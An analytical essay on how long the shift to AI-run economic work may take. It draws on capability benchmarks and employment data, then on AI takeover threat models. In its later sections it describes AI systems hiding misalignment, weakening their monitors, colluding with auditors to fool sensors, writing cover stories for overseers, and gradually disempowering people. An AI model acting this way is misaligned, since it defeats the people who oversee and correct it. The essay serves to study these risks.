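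Energy could also slow growth. Binder calculates that building a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Even at the costs he projects for 2030, switching entirely to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about a year and a half. Growth can also be held back by a shortage of one product that doesn't show up in a table of industries. If only a few firms can make a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, spending more on machinery in general won't quickly produce more of those machines.

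The most important assumption is that robots can do all the work. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. But they would have to be where the work is. AI could use an earpiece to talk a pump salesman through repairing a crusher, but he would still have to get to the mine in Chile. Companies would have to move very large numbers of people, who might refuse to go.

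Voters and governments could also refuse to allow full automation. Binder thinks it would be very hard to stop everywhere, since any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than the rest. The person who reposted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such rapid growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and grants that this prediction may be right.

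The estimates are still useful for judging Cotra's date. If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, and investors immediately started building working robots, there would be tens of millions of them by the early 2030s under the faster version of Binder's model, well within her ten years. Lee could accept every number in that model and keep his own forecast, because the model starts with a robot that he thinks nobody is close to building.

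## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Robots still do very little of the world's physical work, so most of the evidence about the transition comes from work done on computers. If the transition is short, AI should go from failing at most realistic office work to succeeding at most of it within a few years, and firms should soon begin to dismiss the people who did that work. If it is long, AI should improve quickly where answers are easy to check and more slowly elsewhere, and employment should change gradually, at first because firms hire fewer people. The two predictions overlap in the early years because firms need time to react to AI in either case.

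### How long a task AI can finish

METR pays skilled specialists to do a set of tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a specialist two hours. When an AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

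The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month (170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

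METR's estimate of the doubling time depends partly on which tasks it includes. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, and somebody who knew the project would finish sooner. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

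AI's failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes AI more useful than a 50% success rate suggests, because a firm can learn which tasks to give it and keep people on the others.

METR's newest tests include work that needs judgement. In one, AI had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas AI had been clearly below it a year earlier.

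The research group Epoch AI similarly found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have worked hardest.

The growth in time horizons fits a short transition well, but it is weak evidence against a long one, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow for fast invention. They would also predict the gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on work that needs judgement. If that gap closes in the next year or two, their case for a long transition will depend almost entirely on how slowly organisations change.

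### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work because it tests AI on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. AI succeeds at a project only if its result is at least as good as the human professional's.

In October 2025 the best AI succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Three other models in the same comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

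A rise of this size can make AI worth trying first even if it still fails at most projects. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200 for a project. Trying AI first costs $10, plus $40 to check its work, and if the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 15.8%, this costs an average of $218 per project, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs $167. Trying AI first starts to save money when the success rate passes 25%, and freelancers then lose about a quarter of their projects almost at once. Even at 41.3%, people still check every project and do most of them.

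#### From 10% to 90% in 17 months?

New technologies often spread along a *logistic* curve, which is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of success multiply by the same factor every month:

odds = share of successes ÷ share of failures

In October 2025 the odds were 2.5 ÷ 97.5, or 0.026. In November 2026 they were 41.3 ÷ 58.7, or 0.70, which is a 27-fold rise in 13 months. Going from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise, so

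months from 10% to 90% = 13 × log(81) ÷ log(27.4) ≈ 17

The curve passes 10% in April 2026 and 90% in September 2027. It gives about 16% for June 2026, close to the 15.8% Fable 5 had scored by around then.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Center for AI Safety gave its newer models better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, so the scores reflect progress in both the models and the software. The first score, 2.5%, is also fragile. The published scores are all consistent with a set of 240 projects, which would make 2.5% six successes. The table shows how small changes to the data affect the result.

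| Data used | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 2.5% and 41.3% | 17 |
| Two fewer successes in October 2025 | 15 |
| Two more successes in October 2025 | 19 |
| The second-best score in November 2026 (21.3%) instead of the best | 24 |

The ceiling matters more than any of these changes. Suppose some projects need abilities that AI will not have for a long time, so its score levels off at 60%. A logistic curve with that ceiling can pass through the same two scores. By February 2027 it would reach 51%, against 60% on the original curve, and a change of scaffolding could easily hide that difference. But the curve with the lower ceiling would never reach 90%. METR avoids fitting logistic curves to time horizons because they look exponential early in their rise, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

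Even a perfect forecast of the index would not tell us when the whole economy will make the transition. A freelance project begins after a client has worked out what she wants and written it down, and ends when she receives the finished files. But the pump company's buyer has to notice that the workshop is running short of seals before anybody asks her to order more, and she has to live with her choice of supplier for years. Managing people, caring for patients and repairing pumps can't be handed over as files. The index also counts projects and doesn't measure their share of the economy.

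The index also measures what AI can do, not what clients use it for. If AI passed 90% in September 2027 and firms took ten years to adopt it, as Davidson guessed, people would still be doing a good deal of this work in the mid-2030s. The index is nonetheless the strongest recent evidence for a short *capability* takeoff, because someone who expected AI to take decades to become capable of remote work would not have predicted a 16-fold rise in 13 months.

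### The same AI inside real organisations

Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and the AI had to gather the background itself, as an employee would. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized the October results for six models on 11 tasks as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average.

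Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which could be a problem for firms that hope to have AI check its own work.

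Work that meets 82% of the requirements can still save a lot of time. If a report takes an employee ten hours and she can check and repair an AI version in five, she and the AI should share the job. But if the mistakes are in the underlying analysis, she may have to start again. Epoch's results don't include repair times, so they show that AI can't replace Epoch's employees, but not how much it could help them.

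The lack of a single success fits a long transition better than a short one. But the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which fits a short one better if the two rounds are comparable. A small research organisation is also an unusual employer. It needs original findings more than most offices do, but it has fewer regulations and less old software that could hinder AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour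 research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

By these figures, AI's 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of the horizon on METR's new tasks. The gap is wider at higher standards of reliability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

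A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, its performance on real work would lag by only 18 months, which would hardly matter for a transition lasting decades. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's success rates still show quick progress. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%), so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If it doubled every seven months, the horizon would grow from two and a half hours to a working month in about three and a half years. That is slower than METR's trend but much faster than electrification. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI, so if they hand over harder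 ones as it improves, the success rates understate its progress.

#### Value for money

Success rates leave out price, which also matters to employers. METR has proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, which compares how much improvement AI and people produce for the money on the same research problem. The horizon is the budget at which the two are equally good value. AI is better value at smaller budgets and people at larger ones.

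The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest in which entrants train a language model as fast as possible. People had spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the older models made no real progress.

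A manager with these results would give the small improvements to AI and the large ones to people. That split would pass Gavenčiak's $1,000 test for a cyborg period. The result is uncertain because METR had little confidence in its estimate of human costs, according to The Decoder. The result also predates Fable 5.2, which is several times better than Opus 4.8 at freelance projects. Both theses predict such a period but differ on how fast the $3,300 will grow, which a single result cannot show.

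### One engineer directing AI

Shared work went well in two large software projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

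The engineers supplied the goal and decided when the result was good enough, but they could not have checked the code line by line. Reading 535,000 lines in 11 days would mean reading about 80 lines a minute for ten hours a day. This is less of a problem for a rewrite than for a new product, because the old program already does what the new one should do, so a computer can run both and compare the results. Companies are also more likely to publicise a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned.

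These projects fit either thesis. People who expect a short transition can point out that AI has replaced most of a team. Those who expect a long one can answer that a human engineer was still in charge, and that cheap rewriting may lead companies to start projects they would not have paid for before. The fall in people per project is clearer than the fall in employment. Smaller teams do weaken engineers' bargaining position, however. A lone engineer can stop a project that depends on her, but her employer has to find only one replacement.

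At OpenAI, the typical researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Researchers therefore value the agents more than a large minority of their colleagues but less than the whole team, which suggests that agents complement human researchers but could also put some of their jobs at risk.

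Use of agents varied widely among researchers at the company that makes them. A researcher at the 90th percentile of spending used $23,000 worth a day, almost ten times as much as the typical researcher. These researchers have plenty of money, and no licensing law limits their use of agents. If adoption is uneven even there, it will probably be slower in a hospital or a tax office. But heavy users' spending also doubled in a month, so a slow start may not last.

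In its Economic Index, Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and tries to separate "automative" use, in which a person hands over a task, from "augmentative" use, in which the person and the AI work on it together. The index doesn't show what happens to the job afterwards. A bookkeeper who delegates her invoices may spend the time she saves chasing late payers, or her employer may decide not to replace her when she leaves. But researchers can compare the two kinds of use with employment in the same occupations.

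### Fewer hires, few dismissals

About half of American workers now use AI, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Official household and business surveys can't show in much detail what has happened to their jobs, because the surveys are too small or leave out workers' ages and occupations. The paper instead uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026.

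They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Calculated in the same way, the gap had been 15% in July 2025. (The 16% figure that Catalini and colleagues used came from an earlier version of the study with a different method.)

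Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

#### Hiring and replacement

Firms can reduce employment by dismissing workers or by hiring fewer new ones as others leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young people came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. If AI had been replacing existing staff, it would have pushed that rate up in exposed occupations.

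Reduced hiring changes a workforce slowly. Suppose the pump company has 100 office workers and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. If it stops hiring, it will still have about 50 after six and a half years and ten after 22. A three-year transition would need mass dismissals, so a sharp rise in the rate at which people lose exposed jobs would be much stronger evidence for it than any fall in hiring. The American payroll records show no such rise up to June 2026, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another team's study that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

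The difference may be small for a young person looking for work. It matters more for human leverage, because experienced workers who keep their jobs can still refuse to cooperate. But a firm that no longer needs to replace people who leave may already need its remaining workers less than their steady employment suggests.

#### How much of it is AI?

Three findings suggest that AI is contributing to the gap. First, the gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Second, it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Third, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and held steady or grew where people mostly use Claude collaboratively. The link between collaborative use and young people's jobs was less clear in more recent releases of Anthropic's index. Among workers over 40, collaborative use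 was associated with slightly higher employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as proof that AI is the cause. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was already widening in some years before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates cuts the young workers' shortfall between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to nine. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a poor job market for graduates in general, although AI could be one reason for that.

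The timing is also puzzling, because the gap was already 15% in July 2025, three months before the best AI completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. AI at that level could not have taken over many whole jobs. But it could have made experienced staff productive enough to need less junior help, or led managers to hold back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. Both explanations fit a drop in hiring better than they fit AI replacing workers.

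Research on other countries has found similar results. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that other researchers have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain as well as the United States. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) finds that French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment has not discernibly fallen.

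The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

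More than half of the 1.5 million depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The decline also began when AI could do very little office work unaided, so AI can hardly explain the first year of it. ADP's records appear to contradict the decline, since they show employment growing even in the jobs most exposed to AI. But those records follow only firms that survived, which tend to grow faster than average, and they classify jobs by exposure to AI rather than as white-collar or blue-collar.

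Call centres should provide an early test because their work takes place by phone and text, companies can easily measure it, and chatbots already do some of it. Revelio Labs found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. At that pace, the industry would take more than 35 years to lose half its jobs.

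So far, employment has changed at the speed we would expect in a long transition. This is weaker evidence against a short transition, which could have begun too recently to appear in these figures. ADP's records end in June 2026, when the best AI could complete about 16% of the freelance projects, and the best score more than doubled in the next five months. An employer who noticed that improvement in November would have had little time to change the next year's budget.

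Where workers go next also affects how long people and AI will share the work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres for another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. AI could also do much of that work, so some of them may have to move again.

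## How the length changes the routes to takeover

AI could take over whether people and AI share economic work for two years or forty, but the routes would differ. Takeover scenarios vary mainly in how fast AI's abilities rise, whether one system or many end up in charge, and how AI acquires goals that people would reject. *Outer misalignment* means developers train AI towards the wrong target and it learns that target well. For example, a police system rewarded for reducing reported crime might make crimes harder to report. *Inner misalignment* means AI picks up some other goal during training, such as staying switched on, even if the target was good.

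The table sorts seven well-known scenarios this way. Paul Christiano wrote the third, fourth and sixth, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote Flash Economy and Production Web. The last scenario comes from Kokotajlo's argument about leads.

| Scenario | Rise in ability | Who takes over | Misalignment | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One system | Either kind | It outgrows its makers and defeats everyone |
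| Flash Economy | Sudden | Many | Outer | AI systems divide the world's industries among themselves |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | People hand over decisions little by little |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | AI controls what its supervisors see |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Automated companies stop serving people |
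| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | AI systems behave well until a crisis, then act |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive lead | Gradual | One | Either kind | One project pulls ahead and defeats the rest |

In a study published in 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and to judge what had probably happened. The respondents did not settle on one route. On average, they gave 16% to a sudden single superintelligence, 18% to the little-by-little story, 16% to the one in which AI systems wait for a crisis, 26% to war and misuse, and the rest to other routes.

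A sudden takeover requires extremely capable AI, because the system starts with almost nothing and has to beat the whole world. But it requires only one or two bad human decisions, such as building the system and releasing it. A gradual takeover can happen with weaker AI, because the AI already runs factories and payments when the trouble starts. However, people would have to keep deploying AI for years while things visibly go wrong, and the usual explanation for this is competition between firms or states. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore makes the sudden scenarios more plausible, while the gradual ones depend more on how well governments and companies respond to bad news.

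### One laboratory pulls ahead

In a short transition, the economy could look ordinary almost to the end. The pump company might still be comparing AI suppliers when the AI at one laboratory starts doing most of the research on its own successors. Each version helps train the next, and after a few rounds the staff can no longer follow the work closely. If one version hides that it is misaligned, it can pass its goals on to the next or weaken the software that monitors it. It could then break into outside systems, or persuade the laboratory and later a government to give it more authority. The laboratory might lead its rivals by only a few months, but Kokotajlo thinks that lead could be decisive if the laboratory kept it.

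Slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection against this than it seems to. Davidson guesses that AI will take ten years to spread from a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them, but that guess is for AI that people can trust and choose to use. Adoption is slow when managers hesitate, professions resist and regulators ask for trials, and a misaligned AI that seizes power doesn't have to wait for any of them.

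Suppose AI does 30% of the world's economic tasks in 2032 and its share is rising by five points a year, although the best systems could already do nearly everything. On that trend, AI would reach 90% in 2044. If the best systems take over in 2033, the remaining eleven years of gradual change won't happen, because they depended on people choosing how to use AI. Cautious deployment can even make the change more abrupt, since it leaves a larger gap between what AI does and what it could do.

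Some delays would continue after an AI seized power. An AI that controlled a government would still have too few robots to run the power stations, and in the faster version of Binder's model the world needs about four years to build the first 20 million robots. Human and AI work would both be necessary during those years, so the transition period would continue under AI rule. An AI that took over early would also run many things badly at first, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI must learn each sector's unwritten knowledge on the job.

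#### Models that stay inside

Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that a few companies already have a wide gap between what their AI can do and what it is used for. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

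The sources are anonymous and the companies did not confirm the details, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains models it does not intend to release. An unreleased model is not always a large improvement, and Anthropic described this one as a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

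If this pattern continues, the transition could be short inside the AI laboratories and long outside them. AI might do nearly all the research at two or three companies while hospitals, tax offices and pump makers are still learning to use much weaker systems. Someone who watched only public models could miss the change. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit the old rate of progress, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic is clear only when the internal models are included.

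Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but it also means that outside defenders have older AI and fewer people might notice that something is wrong. And it puts the strongest AI to work designing its successors, where hidden goals could do the most damage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Her sources added that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

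### The Production Web

Critch's 2021 story of the Production Web begins when researchers publish a method that combines language with planning. Software companies use the method to sell "management assistants", which study a firm's accounts, messages and working habits and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the assistants can direct staff without them, and firms use the assistants to replace managers at every level, including the most senior.

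Firms that keep human managers are slower and lose business. The automated firms find it easiest to trade with one another, because an automated supplier answers at once and in a form that software can use. Together they eventually form a production web, a network of firms that produces almost everything it needs, from ore to machines to electricity. The pump company is now part of this web. It sells to automated mines and buys from automated mills, and no human has approved a sale for years.

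People are rich at this stage, or at least the shareholders are. Board members and regulators have doubts, but the decisions are too fast and too complicated for them to judge. The firms also spend money to keep people happy. Eventually everyone realises that the firms have been pursuing a goal close to "produce and trade as much as possible", with no concern for human life. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms can defend their industrial plants. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

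Flash Economy is nearly the same story, but faster. Several systems become superintelligent within months, and in the first year many people get free housing and food. By the second year they depend completely on the machine economy, and any state that tries to slow down falls behind. In the slower version, people have many years to object, so competitive pressure has to outweigh their objections every time.

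Christiano's main criticism was that the AI in the story is already misaligned with the people it works for. An AI that served the pump company's shareholders would warn them that the company was about to ruin their water supply, and they would tell it to stop. Critch replied that aligning each system with its owner may only delay the result, because owners who restrain their firms lose to owners who don't. Replacing any one participant with a better one therefore changes little. Similarly, fishermen may all keep fishing even when they know the fish are running out, because no single boat can save the stock by stopping.

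Fisheries sometimes recover when a government sets and enforces quotas, and Christiano noted in 2014 that governments can confiscate a dangerous firm's assets. The Production Web scenario therefore requires governments to fail as well as the market. That is more plausible if the web crosses many borders and a state that acts alone becomes poorer than its neighbours. But as long as police and soldiers are still human, they need drinking water too, which makes it harder to believe that governments would fail to act.

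#### Repairs that work for a while

Whether a long transition ends this badly also depends on how well people can correct AI with small repairs. If repairs work well, each failure leads to a better system and the transition goes fine. If they hardly work, people see repeated failures and may refuse to continue the transition.

The dangerous case is a period of intermediate length. In Christiano's story about AI that controls what its supervisors see, a factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it and reports revenue that never existed. People find out and install better sensors and stricter audits, which work until the systems become good enough to fool those too. Each repair makes the AI look safer and encourages people to give it more to do. By the time the systems do better by controlling the sensors than by doing the work, they control enough to stop people from taking the sensors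 back.

### Power without work

The Production Web needs AI with a bad goal, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sets out to gain power. States, companies and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. A government that treats its people badly enough loses taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and a company that treats its staff badly enough loses them.

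AI removes the need for human workers, and this weakens people's other protections too. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to please them. A government that taxes AI companies and polices the streets with machines has less to fear from protests. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, and AI that writes most of the news can make these changes seem normal.

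Oil-rich countries are a mild example. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are less accountable to their citizens than others are. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needed its citizens to run everything else.

#### Bargaining from dependence

How much can people get in return for work that AI still needs? Their threat is to stop, so a rough upper limit is

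cost of a refusal = loss per day × days until someone or something can replace them

Suppose a power station with a crew of 50 supplies electricity worth $1 million a day. If training another crew takes 200 days, a walkout would cost the owner up to $200 million, or $4 million per worker. If robots could replace the crew in ten days, it would cost up to $10 million, or $200,000 per worker, even though the crew's work is just as necessary. The calculation is the same whether the owner is a company, a government or an AI that has seized power.

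The threat works only if the crew acts together, since the owner would hardly notice the loss of one person. The threat also gives the owner a reason to buy robots sooner. The crew has little reason to trust a promise of good treatment after the robots arrive, because by then nobody can punish the owner for breaking it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a similar problem in nineteenth-century Europe. They argued that elites who feared revolution extended the vote because people would not have trusted them to keep promises of money once the danger had passed.

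By the same reasoning, people who still have leverage over AI or its owners should use that leverage to gain lasting powers, such as ownership, legal rights or physical control of data centres, rather than higher wages. A long transition gives them more time to do this. But the vote lasted in Europe partly because states kept needing workers and soldiers, and nobody knows how well such powers would survive if that need disappeared permanently.

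#### Criticisms of the argument

Pensioners do no paid work and still have plenty of political influence. People without jobs could likewise vote and live on what they own. One reply is that pensioners live among workers, who support them through taxes and labour and expect to retire too. Property also depends on courts and police. If AI ran them, ownership would be secure only as long as the AI enforced it, so the alignment of those systems would be very important.

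Another criticism is that people can lose their influence without coming to harm. If the economy grew a thousandfold, supporting everybody at today's standard of living would take a tenth of a percent of output. But someone with power would still have to want to do this, and people have driven many species to extinction even though saving them would have cost very little.

Critics also ask why aligned AI wouldn't help people avoid all this. It might, for instance by explaining to voters what a law would do to their influence in twenty years. But each firm or state may still gain by going ahead, as with the Production Web. Or the owners may understand what is happening and be content with it, if they benefit. A small group that rules through obedient AI would leave most people powerless, but that isn't an AI takeover as long as the group is really in charge.

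People's share of income may stay high until automation is almost complete, so even a forty-year transition could give them very little economic warning before they lost their influence, unless they were already tracking how many workers the economy could not replace.

### What extra years give people, and what they cost

A longer transition should bring more *warning signs*. When thousands of firms use AI, some failures become public, like the false revenue in Christiano's story. In a short transition, most failures happen inside laboratories, which decide what to disclose. But a long transition doesn't guarantee a scandal. If AI can plan years ahead from the start, the factory's AI and the auditor's AI may both decide to wait because they expect people to discover the fraud eventually. Small disasters can also weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a larger one.

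A longer transition also gives people more time to test safeguards. If testing and correcting a safeguard takes six months, a two-year transition allows four rounds and a twenty-year one allows forty. The rounds would not all be equally informative, because a safeguard that repeatedly contains AIs that can't tell they are being tested may still fail against one that can.

The speed of takeoff also affects who does this work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, so the people who were already worried would do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems cause many of the same problems first, and companies pay engineers to fix them because the problems cost money. Worried researchers should in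 that case look for problems that industry will not work on. For example, companies would give plenty of attention to an AI that cheats on invoices, but they might give none to an AI that behaves perfectly until it could take over, because it would be an excellent product.

Developments in 2026 mix the two. Companies have had many alarming failures to learn from, as Shlegeris expected of a slow takeoff, but a few firms hold the strongest models, and few outsiders can work on them.

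Defenders could also get *help from AI*. Over twenty years, they could come to know one generation of AI well and use it to monitor the next. Over two years, they may have to choose between an older system that is too weak to understand the new one and a recent system that may share the new one's faults. People outside the laboratories would have only the older system.

On the other hand, a long transition gives *more AI systems access* to money, machines and confidential information. Systems from different makers can check one another, and a single failure need not be fatal. But more systems can fail, and each has had longer to become indispensable.

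*Switching AI off* becomes steadily more disruptive for the same reason. Early in the transition, the pump company can switch off its AI buyer and give the work back to a person who remembers how to do it. Twenty years later, that person has retired and nobody else has learned the job. A country that switched off its AI then might lose its payments, hospital records and food deliveries in the same week. In a short transition, the economy hardly uses the dangerous system and could manage without it. Switching it off would mainly hurt one company, which would lose its lead, and that company may be the only one able to do it in time.

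#### Could a slow takeoff be worse?

More years also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If the chance of a takeover is *r* in every year of the transition, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^years

If the yearly risk of takeover is 20%, a two-year transition carries a total risk of 36%. A twenty-year transition is safer only if people bring the yearly risk below about 2.2%. At 5% a year, the total risk over twenty years would be 64%.

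People who would prefer a fast takeoff add that it might leave one careful laboratory in charge, with no rivals to force it to hurry. In a slow takeoff, many groups get access to powerful AI, and the least careful can pressure the others to move faster. States also have longer to fear each other's progress and perhaps go to war over it.

The formula assumes that each year adds risk. If the risk comes from each new generation of AI instead, spreading the same generations over more years doesn't increase it and gives people time to study each one. Both probably contribute. War and theft can happen in any year, while the danger that AI outwits its supervisors rises mainly when somebody trains a more capable system. Extra time therefore helps most when it comes from new systems arriving more slowly, and much less if AI improves quickly and only its adoption is slow.

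Preferring a fast takeoff also means relying on the leading laboratory to be careful and to succeed almost on its first attempt. After the failures of 2026, that seems the worse choice.

### The order in which AI takes over different work

Two transitions of equal length can carry very different risks if AI takes over the same kinds of work in a different order. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of whether AI masters coordination before it masters AI research. If coordination comes first, governments could use AI to find terms that several countries would accept, and to check data centres for forbidden training, before the most dangerous systems exist.

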